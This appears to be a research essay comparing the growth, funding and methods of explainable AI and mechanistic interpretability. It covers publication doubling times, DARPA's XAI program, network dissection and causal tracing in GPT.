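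Other studies of explainable AI give totals but few usable yearly figures. Shrinivasa, Swamy and colleagues (2026), in *A Bibliometric Analysis of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, searched the free index OpenAlex for "explainable AI", "XAI", "interpretable machine learning" or "explainability". They retrieved 3,000 documents and kept 1,521, dated 2016 to 2025. The figure of 3,000 looks like a download limit, and the papers average 123 citations each, so the set is probably a sample of prominent work rather than a count of the field. They report few papers before 2018, a steep rise after 2020, and a fall in 2025 that they attribute to slow indexing.

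Shrinivasa and colleagues also describe a study by Celepkolu and others, who found 13,961 records in Web of Science and growth of about 62% by 2024. A third study, by Sharma and others, found 4,781 papers from 2004 to 2023 in Scopus, another subscription index. Santana, Souza and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, describe that study's curve as low until mid-2017 and much steeper from 2018.

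These totals differ too much to show how large the literature is, but the growth rates agree better. The number of explainable AI papers rose by 54% in 2024 in both the Lens and the Web of Science search by Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, not far from Celepkolu's 62%.

### Doubling times

If a literature doubles every $T$ years, then after $t$ years it is $2^{t/T}$ times as large. Solving for $T$ gives

$$T=\frac{t\,\ln 2}{\ln(N_2/N_1)}$$

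where $N_1$ is the number of papers in the starting year and $N_2$ the number $t$ years later. For explainable AI in Web of Science, the count went from 934 in 2022 to 1,963 in 2024:

$$T=\frac{2\times 0.693}{\ln(1963/934)}=\frac{1.386}{0.743}\approx 1.9\text{ years}$$

For mechanistic interpretability at the five conferences, it went from 13 in 2023 to 100 in 2025:

$$T=\frac{2\times 0.693}{\ln(100/13)}=\frac{1.386}{2.040}\approx 0.7\text{ years}$$

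Explainable AI was doubling about every 22 months and mechanistic interpretability about every eight. The Web of Science figures for mechanistic interpretability (3 to 23) also give eight months, but such small counts make the estimate fragile. Two more papers from 2022 would have changed it to 11 months.

The comparison also favors the younger field, because small literatures can grow very fast. Web of Science had 22 papers on explainable AI in 2018, about as many as the 23 on mechanistic interpretability in 2024. Over the next four years the explainable AI count rose to 934, doubling about every nine months. By this measure, mechanistic interpretability is growing at roughly the rate explainable AI did at the same size, but it is unknown whether it can sustain that rate for four years.

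Khanbayov and Kurban expect the growth of mechanistic interpretability to slow. They suggest that the field could reach 300 to 500 papers a year at the five conferences by 2027, which implies a doubling time of 10 to 15 months. Their forecasting method has a modest record. When they applied it to data up to 2022, only 19 of the 71 topics it flagged as likely to surge had tripled by 2025.

### The share of machine learning papers

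Almost every subject in machine learning has more papers than it used to. The five conferences accepted 2,445 papers in 2017 and 19,800 in 2025, a doubling time of about two years and eight months. A subject that grew at that rate would have kept the same share of accepted papers.

Mechanistic interpretability's share of accepted papers rose from 0.11% in 2023 to 0.19% in 2024 and 0.51% in 2025, or from about one paper in 930 to one in 200. The number of papers rose by a factor of 7.7, but the share rose by a factor of 4.7 because the conferences also grew. The field grew faster than research on language models, the systems it mostly studies. Papers with a language-model keyword rose from 944 in 2023 to 3,720 in 2025. Over that period, the ratio went from one mechanistic interpretability paper for every 73 language-model papers to one for every 37.

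No study gives a comparable total of papers from which to calculate explainable AI's share. But Khanbayov and Kurban report that papers with the older keyword "interpretability" peaked at 4.4 times their 2022 number within the next three years. The conferences were at most 2.3 times as large by then, so the keyword's share of papers rose to at least about 1.9 times its 2022 level.

A rougher check compares the Lens counts with the conference totals. From 2017 to 2021, the number of explainable AI papers in the Lens grew 28-fold, while the number of conference papers grew 3.2-fold. From 2021 to 2023 both grew 1.5-fold, so explainable AI may have grown no faster than machine learning as a whole for those two years before it sped up again. But the conferences are a poor denominator for this literature, because much of it appears in medical and engineering journals. A proper calculation would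 use all machine learning papers in the Lens.

### What a search string leaves out and lets in

A small change in the search phrase can greatly change the count. For 2024, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka found 64 papers in Web of Science with "interpretable artificial intelligence" and 960 with "interpretable machine learning". A search for "explainable artificial intelligence" alone misses any of those 960 that do not contain it.

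Jacovi (2023), in *Trends in Explainable AI (XAI) Literature*, tried to measure how many papers a keyword search misses. He searched the database Semantic Scholar for papers whose title or abstract matched at least two of 20 keywords, including "saliency" and "feature attribution". The search found 3,101 papers, and of 100 sampled at random, 99 were relevant. Adding papers from hand-made reading lists and citations brought the total to 5,199. The keyword search had found about 60% of this collection, which runs to the end of 2022 and probably misses less-cited work.

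Looser searches instead return many irrelevant papers. *On Behalf of the Stakeholders* (2024), a survey of interpretability in language research, found 14,676 papers with a list of queries to the same database and kept 2,009 after using a language model to remove irrelevant ones. The word "mechanistic" is even looser, because biologists and engineers also use it for models built from known causes. Most of Kowalska and Kwaśnicka's results from PubMed, a medical database, were about medicine, including a paper that combined machine learning with a mechanistic model of a brain tumor.

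The abbreviation "XAI" has had a second meaning since 2023, when Elon Musk founded a company called xAI. Santana and colleagues found that Google searches on explainable AI reached a high plateau in 2025 and took this as a sign that the subject had become established. But their list of fast-rising queries included "XAI Musk", "Grok" (the company's chatbot) and "XAI coin". For the Lens series, Matos and colleagues searched for "XAI" alongside words such as "privacy" and did not check the papers by hand, so the sudden rise to 3,367 papers in 2025 may include work on Grok. The Web of Science search avoids this problem because it spelled the phrase out, but it has no 2025 figure to compare.

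The largest omission from a search for "mechanistic interpretability" is work from before the label existed. One example is a 2015 study that Barez and colleagues include in the field's history, in which Karpathy and others found single neurons in a language model that tracked quotation marks, brackets or line length. The search would also miss many older probing studies, although Kowalska and Kwaśnicka note that researchers now often class probing as a mechanistic method.

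Later, authors adopted the label because others were using it. Saphra and Wiegreffe quote Olah's remark that the label has become "an umbrella term for a variety of other things", and they cite a 2024 post by Neel Nanda, who was pleased that people outside effective altruism now used it for their work. When a researcher who has studied attention heads since 2019 starts to call that work mechanistic, the count goes up even though her work hasn't changed. Some of the rise from 13 papers to 100 must be relabeling, but nobody has measured how much. One could sample the 2025 papers and check whether the researchers had published similar work earlier under another name.

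### Reports that never reach a database

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka list 11 milestones in mechanistic interpretability, from the introduction of circuits in 2020 to several methods from 2023. At least two of them, the mathematical framework for transformers (2021) and the demonstration of superposition in toy models (2022), first appeared on Anthropic's website, as did the company's later work on sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing. A count of conference papers excludes these reports, although many of the counted papers build on them.

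Leaving out web reports makes the field look smaller, but it can also exaggerate its growth. Suppose researchers produce 100 pieces of work every year, and 10 go to conferences in one year and 30 two years later, while the rest stay on blogs. The conference count triples, but the amount of research stays the same. Something like this probably happened after mid-2023, when people who had posted mainly on forums began to submit to academic meetings. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka included preprints in their Scopus search, which catches some work that never reached a conference, but not posts that exist only on a website.

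### Did the explainable AI curve bend in 2017 or 2021?

On an ordinary graph, a literature that doubles at a steady rate looks flat at first and then seems to shoot upward, even though its growth rate hasn't changed. To check for a real change in the rate, the Lens series can be split into equal periods around the dates of DARPA's program, which gives the following.

| Period | Papers a year, start to end | Doubling time |
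|---|---|---|
| 2013–2017 | 9 to 23 | 3 years |
| 2017–2021 | 23 to 648 | 10 months |
| 2021–2025 | 648 to 3,367 | 20 months |

Growth accelerated after 2017, and the largest jump was from 23 papers to 73 in 2018. Other counts also rise sharply that year. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022), a review of papers at major conferences, found five relevant papers from 2014, three from 2015, a steady rise from 2016 and a marked increase in 2018. DARPA's teams began work in May 2017, so the timing is consistent with their having contributed to the increase.

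But at about the same time, LIME (2016) and SHAP (2017) gave anyone with a model a method to apply, and the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018. Jacovi found that explainable AI papers outside computer science grew especially fast in 2016, 2018 and 2021. The 2016 growth came before the program, and he saw the same pattern in medicine, which was not one of the program's two problem areas. The program's own papers cannot account for much of the rise either. If each of DARPA's 12 teams had published ten papers a year, which is a generous guess, they would have produced 120, less than a fifth of the Lens total for 2021.

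DARPA's influence on the vocabulary is more plausible. In 2018 Web of Science had 22 papers with "explainable artificial intelligence" and 33 with either "interpretable artificial intelligence" or "interpretable machine learning". By 2024 "explainable artificial intelligence" was about twice as common as "interpretable machine learning". A program that popularized a name would produce this pattern even if it caused no additional research, because the number of papers using the name would still rise.

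The number of papers did not fall after 2021. Growth in the Lens slowed from 101% in 2021 to 45% in 2022 and 6% in 2023, then recovered to 54% and 120% in the next two years. The Web of Science count rose by 36% in 2023, so the near-standstill that year was probably peculiar to the Lens search. Whatever DARPA's program contributed, others kept publishing after its funding ended. If the field had depended on that money, the number of papers should have fallen within a year or two, allowing for delays in publication.

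### Did the mechanistic interpretability curve bend after 2021 or after 2023?

These counts are too sparse to test whether growth changed in 2021, because that takes at least three years of figures and Web of Science has only isolated papers before 2022. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka see a notable rise in Scopus papers from 2020 and link it to the introduction of the term, but they warn that their broader search picked up papers from other disciplines.

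Growth may have accelerated after 2023, but the evidence is weak. The conference count doubled from 13 to 27 in 2024, then grew 3.7-fold to 100 in 2025. At a constant growth rate it would have reached 36 in 2024, and a gap of nine papers could easily come from chance or from the keywords a few authors chose. The Web of Science count slowed instead, tripling in 2023 and growing slightly less in 2024.

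If the acceleration is real, Anthropic's publication of features from Claude 3 Sonnet or the Vienna workshop of July 2024 could have drawn people in. Both came soon before the 2025 conference papers were submitted, between autumn 2024 and spring 2025. But the workshop accepted 93 papers, so many researchers were already at work before it opened, and its organizers presumably held it because they knew that. The workshop may therefore have been as much a result of the growth as a cause. Yearly totals cannot distinguish cause from effect here, but interviewing new authors or checking which earlier work their first papers cite might.

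## Government-funded and company-led interpretability compared

DARPA's Explainable AI program and the interpretability teams at AI companies both tried to make neural networks easier to understand, but for different people. Gunning and Aha describe the program's target as "an end user who depends on decisions or recommendations produced by an AI system". The company teams mostly intended their work for other researchers and for colleagues who had to judge whether a model was safe to release.

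| | DARPA's Explainable AI program | Interpretability led by AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid | The US Defense Department | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for their own teams; charities and investors for many others |
| Who needed the explanation | Analysts and operators who use a system | Researchers and developers who study or build a model |
| What counted as success | People predict the system better, do their task better and trust it when they should | Changing a part of the network changes the output as the explanation predicts |
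| What they published, and where | Conference and journal papers, and a software toolkit | Articles in Distill, on company websites and on forums; more conference papers from 2023 |
| How people entered | Universities and companies bid for contracts and assigned staff and students | Companies hired them, or they learned through online guides, MATS and ARENA |
| What ended or could end the money | The program's four-year term | A change of strategy at a company, or of opinion among donors or investors |

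DARPA's standard of success tests whether an explanation helps its users, while the companies' standard tests whether it describes the model correctly. Gunning and Aha thought an automatic measure of explainability would be convenient, but insisted on experiments with people. Anthropic's researchers swapped in the features for California to confirm that Claude 3.5 Haiku had worked out "Texas" on the way to "Austin", but that result doesn't show whether seeing the graph would help a customer judge Claude's answers. A DARPA team could help its users with an explanation that misdescribed the network. However, DARPA's evaluation framework offered "extra credit" for finding and correcting the system's errors, which is closer to what the company researchers do when they alter a model.

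DARPA's teams knew from the start that their funding would last about four years. OpenAI's Superalignment group lasted ten months, shorter than the first phase of DARPA's program.

### Intervals between the milestones

In the next table, the early landmark for explainable AI is Zeiler and Fergus's 2013 paper, and the one for mechanistic interpretability is "Zoom In". The figures count calendar months, so each can be off by up to a month.

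| Interval | Explainable AI | Mechanistic interpretability |
|---|---|---|
| Landmark paper to first workshop | 31 (November 2013 to June 2016) | 52 (March 2020 to July 2024) |
| First workshop to start of the main funding | 11 (June 2016 to May 2017) | Funding came at least 52 months earlier |
| First workshop to second in the series | 14 (June 2016 to August 2017) | 17 (July 2024 to December 2025) |
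| First workshop to tutorial at ICML | 14 (June 2016 to August 2017) | 12 (July 2024 to July 2025) |
| First workshop to early broad review | 27 (June 2016 to September 2018) | Review came 3 months earlier |
| Length of the main funding | 48 (May 2017 to May 2021) | At least 80 by November 2026 |

Mechanistic interpretability had funders before it held a public meeting, while explainable AI met publicly before it had a large funder. This difference probably explains much of the 52-month wait for mechanistic interpretability's first public meeting. Explainable AI researchers in 2016 worked for many employers and needed a workshop to meet each other, whereas Olah's colleagues already shared an office, a Slack channel and somewhere to publish. Once public meetings began, the two fields took similar amounts of time to reach a second workshop and a first tutorial.

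The first row depends heavily on which landmark the count starts from. Mechanistic interpretability also took 31 months to reach its first workshop, counting from Anthropic's first Transformer Circuits paper in December 2021. But Barez and colleagues include Zeiler and Fergus's paper in its history, and counting from that paper gives 128 months. The choice between these figures depends on whether there are two fields here or one.

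### Network dissection

One method belongs to both histories. Gunning covered network dissection in a 2019 talk about DARPA's program, according to the contents list in Class Central's *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence*. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, had introduced the method at MIT to measure whether single units in an image classifier correspond to things people can name. A unit here is a detector that the network applies at every position in a picture, producing a map of where it responds. The method has three steps:

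1. Collect pictures in which people have labeled objects, parts, materials, textures and colors, mostly pixel by pixel. The MIT collection allowed 1,197 concepts to be tested.
2. Run the pictures through the network and mark, for each unit, the areas where its activation is among its highest 0.5%.
3. Compare those areas with the labeled areas for each concept.

The score for unit $k$ and concept $c$ is

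$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c}=\frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

where $M_k(x)$ is the area of picture $x$ that the unit marks and $L_c(x)$ is the area labeled with the concept. Suppose a unit marks 100 pixels, dogs cover 150, and 50 pixels are in both. Together the two areas cover 200 pixels, so the unit scores 0.25 for "dog". Bau and colleagues called a unit a detector if it scored above 0.04. That is lenient, but they report that other thresholds left the ranking of networks unchanged.

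They also asked people on Mechanical Turk whether the automatic labels described what the units responded to. In the last of five layers, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by other people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% and 82%, partly because the collection had few names for simple patterns.

Bau and colleagues then tested an earlier paper's finding that random mixtures of units are as easy to interpret as the units themselves. They replaced the 256 units of one layer with random mixtures that preserved all the information, so the network could classify pictures as well as before. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. The network had therefore aligned many concepts with single units, which supports part of what Cammarata argued about neurons nine years later. The test cannot show whether other concepts are spread over particular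 groups of units, because the method scores units one at a time.

### What DARPA's money paid for

DARPA funded some of the later work on network dissection, but not its invention. The original 2017 paper credits the National Science Foundation, a Defense Department fellowship and several companies. It doesn't mention DARPA's Explainable AI program, whose teams started work a month after the paper appeared. MIT then joined the program as part of Raytheon BBN's team. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), an extended version revised in June 2018, acknowledges a grant from the program.

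The extended version used the labels to explain single decisions. A simple classifier on top of the network adds up the units' activations $x_n$, each multiplied by a weight $w_n$, so the units with the largest products $w_n x_n$ contributed most to the answer. For a photograph classified as "fishing", these units detected a person, a tree, a river and water. In another case, the classifier misclassified gardening as cutting vegetables because a unit had identified the ground as a table.

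Raytheon BBN wanted to turn such labels into sentences for its users. Gunning and Aha give the example "this object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars". A neuron's label could therefore serve both an analyst who wanted a reason and a researcher who wanted to know what the network had learned. But the label explained only the final sum, not how the network detected a wheel.

The MIT researchers also began to test the causal effects of units. In *GAN Dissection* (2018), Bau, Zhu and colleagues applied the method to generative adversarial networks, which produce pictures instead of classifying them. They first looked for units whose activity matched, for example, the trees in a generated picture. They then forced those units off and on, compared how much of the object appeared in the two pictures, and averaged the difference over many pictures and positions, according to *Generative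 Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025). Causal tests of this kind later defined the narrow technical sense of "mechanistic". Two related papers, *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (2019) and *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), acknowledge support from DARPA's Explainable AI program.

### From image units to facts in GPT

The same grant helped to pay for a paper that mechanistic interpretability researchers adopted. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked where a language model stores a fact such as the location of the Space Needle. Their method, causal tracing, is a variant of activation patching that runs the model three times:

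1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the words "The Space Needle", and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back one saved activation $h$ and measure how much of the probability returns.

The effect of that activation is

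$$\mathrm{IE}(h)=P_{*,\,h}[\text{Seattle}]-P_{*}[\text{Seattle}]$$

where $P_*$ is the probability in the corrupted run and $P_{*,h}$ the probability after the researchers restore $h$. They tried 1,000 facts on GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activations at a single place, the last token of the subject's name in layer 15, brought back 8.7 points. When they restored the output of one layer's components at that token, MLP layers recovered at most 6.6 points and attention layers 1.6.

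Meng and colleagues concluded that MLP layers in the middle of the network recall facts about a subject. To test this, they changed the weights of one such layer so that the model would associate the subject with a false fact. In tests on 7,500 invented facts, the edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one for 96.4% of reworded prompts. On prompts about similar subjects that should not have changed, its score fell only from 78.1% to 75.4%. The edits worked in only one direction, so teaching the model that the Space Needle is in a particular city did not teach it that the city's landmark is the Space Needle.

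A successful edit shows that a layer can hold a fact, but it doesn't show that the fact was there originally. Meng and colleagues suspected that any of the middle layers could store a given fact equally well.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" acknowledges an AI alignment grant from Open Philanthropy and two grants from DARPA. One of the DARPA grants came from the Explainable AI program and has the same number as the grant listed in the 2018 revision of the network dissection paper. The GPT paper appeared in February 2022, nine months after the program's planned end, so the grant was either extended or used for the early work. Saphra and Wiegreffe identify this as the paper that Nanda's 2022 guide credited with activation patching, so Nanda was referring newcomers to work funded by both a defense agency and a charity.

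### The people who crossed over

David Bau is the clearest personal link between DARPA's program and the later community. He moved from MIT to Northeastern, helped organize the New England workshops on mechanistic interpretability, and now leads the National Deep Inference Fabric. NSF is paying the Fabric's $9 million grant in stages. According to a record on HigherGov, which republishes federal award records, the government had committed $6,191,643 of it, up from $1,609,400 at the start. Antonio Torralba, who worked with Bau on network dissection, spoke at the 2025 workshop on mechanistic interpretability for vision.

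As far as the record shows, Been Kim, a founder of the 2016 workshop on human interpretability, did not come through DARPA's program. She gained influence partly by criticizing existing methods. She co-wrote "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" (2018), which showed that some saliency maps hardly change when researchers scramble the network's weights. Saphra and Wiegreffe list it among the papers that were adding to doubts about saliency when Olah chose the word "mechanistic". So explainable AI researchers supplied some of the evidence that made Olah want a separate name. Kim later worked on the AlphaZero chess study and gave a keynote at the mechanistic interpretability workshop in San Diego.

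The people who moved from government-funded to company-led interpretability had mostly studied networks' internals or tested explanation methods. None of the psychologists and interface designers on DARPA's teams seems to have made a similar move, although the program treated their work as essential.

### Code and measurements that stayed behind

There is no sign that the company interpretability teams adopted DARPA's toolkit, XAITK. They and their followers use tools built for language models, such as TransformerLens. XAITK's *Capabilities by Tag* lists contributions as varied as a library for readable probability models, a method that writes explanations of image classifications, and advice on running remote experiments with people. Kitware built its part of the toolkit from interchangeable pieces so that it would work with other software, and the Pentagon now uses it to test image models.

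Other researchers could adopt the network dissection code more easily because it was public from the start and worked on any standard image network. Meng and colleagues also released their code and test data, including a set of false facts for testing editing methods.

The lessons of DARPA's user studies, which involved about 12,700 people, have spread the least beyond the program. Researchers at Oregon State, which led one of the teams, kept refining the measurements. In a study with 69 participants, Hamid, Dodge and colleagues addressed the problem that the usual way of scoring people's predictions of an AI's behavior can mislead. They tried a newer measure, "Loss in Value", to find out which people an explanation served well, and when. The problem applies directly to mechanistic interpretability, because Barez and colleagues recommend testing human understanding by how accurately people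 predict a model. The user studies are worth reading before running such tests.

### One field or two

Explainable AI and mechanistic interpretability can be read as successive stages of a single field. Barez and colleagues give this reading some support, writing that early studies of networks' internals arose in separate communities and that "previously scattered research communities increasingly converged under this term", meaning mechanistic interpretability. They also connect present debates with earlier ones about LIME, SHAP and saliency maps. Yet their account of how the field grew, from Minsky and Papert to sparse autoencoders, is about researchers who study networks' internals. It leaves out DARPA's program, much of which was about the people who use networks.

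Citation overlap would be the best evidence, but nobody appears to have measured it. A researcher could count the works cited both by papers from the World Conference on Explainable Artificial Intelligence and by papers from the mechanistic interpretability workshops. The overlap between those workshops and BlackboxNLP would be a useful comparison, since both groups mostly study language models.

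At least one DARPA-funded paper drew on both explainable AI and mechanistic interpretability, though a single paper can't show how common this was. In that paper, Meng and colleagues cite Anthropic's first Transformer Circuits paper, published months earlier, for its account of how attention copies information. They also compare causal tracing with integrated gradients, a saliency method, and find causal tracing more informative.

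Their venues suggest that explainable AI and mechanistic interpretability are separate fields. Both workshop series began at ICML, but eight years apart and with different organizers, and only explainable AI has its own annual conference. The fields overlap in a few places. For example, a computer vision workshop on explainable AI accepted a paper in 2026 on transcoders, a mechanistic interpretability method.

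The explainable AI literature kept growing after mechanistic interpretability began, so the two were not successive stages. Network dissection also came before DARPA's program, so the study of units did not grow out of it. But the same grant number appears on a paper about labeling image units and on one about editing facts in GPT, so the two fields were not entirely separate either, with only a name in common.

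The evidence better fits a history of two lines of research. One studies the insides of networks and has continued without a break, funded at different times by defense agencies, charities and companies. The other studies what explanations do for users. It was part of DARPA's program for a time but did not join the company-led work. People who date interpretability from Zeiler and Fergus are following the first line, and those who start with expert systems that explained their own reasoning are mostly following the second.

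### Whether each needed its main funder

Explainable AI would very probably have formed without DARPA, since the first workshop and LIME came before the program and papers kept appearing after it ended. The acknowledgements in the network dissection papers also support this, because the researchers already had a working method and other sponsors.

Without DARPA, the field might be better known by another name and might have run fewer experiments on people. Such experiments were rare at the early workshops, but DARPA required them of every team. Medical researchers later ran many without DARPA, so the program probably started them earlier and on a larger scale.

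The methods of mechanistic interpretability would probably have appeared without the large AI companies. Language researchers were already intervening on models' internals by 2020, and Bau's group developed causal tracing with public and charitable money. The strongest evidence is that Cunningham and colleagues, working mostly outside the large companies, independently reached nearly the same sparse autoencoder method as Anthropic and published at about the same time. But their work depended on Pythia, a set of language models released by a nonprofit, so someone still had to pay for the models.

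The companies were probably necessary for the work on the most capable models, because they keep those models' weights private. They also employed the small group that gave the field its name and early examples. Olah continued the program as he moved from Google to OpenAI to Anthropic, so it did not depend on any one company, but each move required another company willing to fund research with no obvious product.

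Comparing spending cannot settle either argument, because DARPA published budgets for only three years of its program and the companies have not published what their interpretability teams cost.
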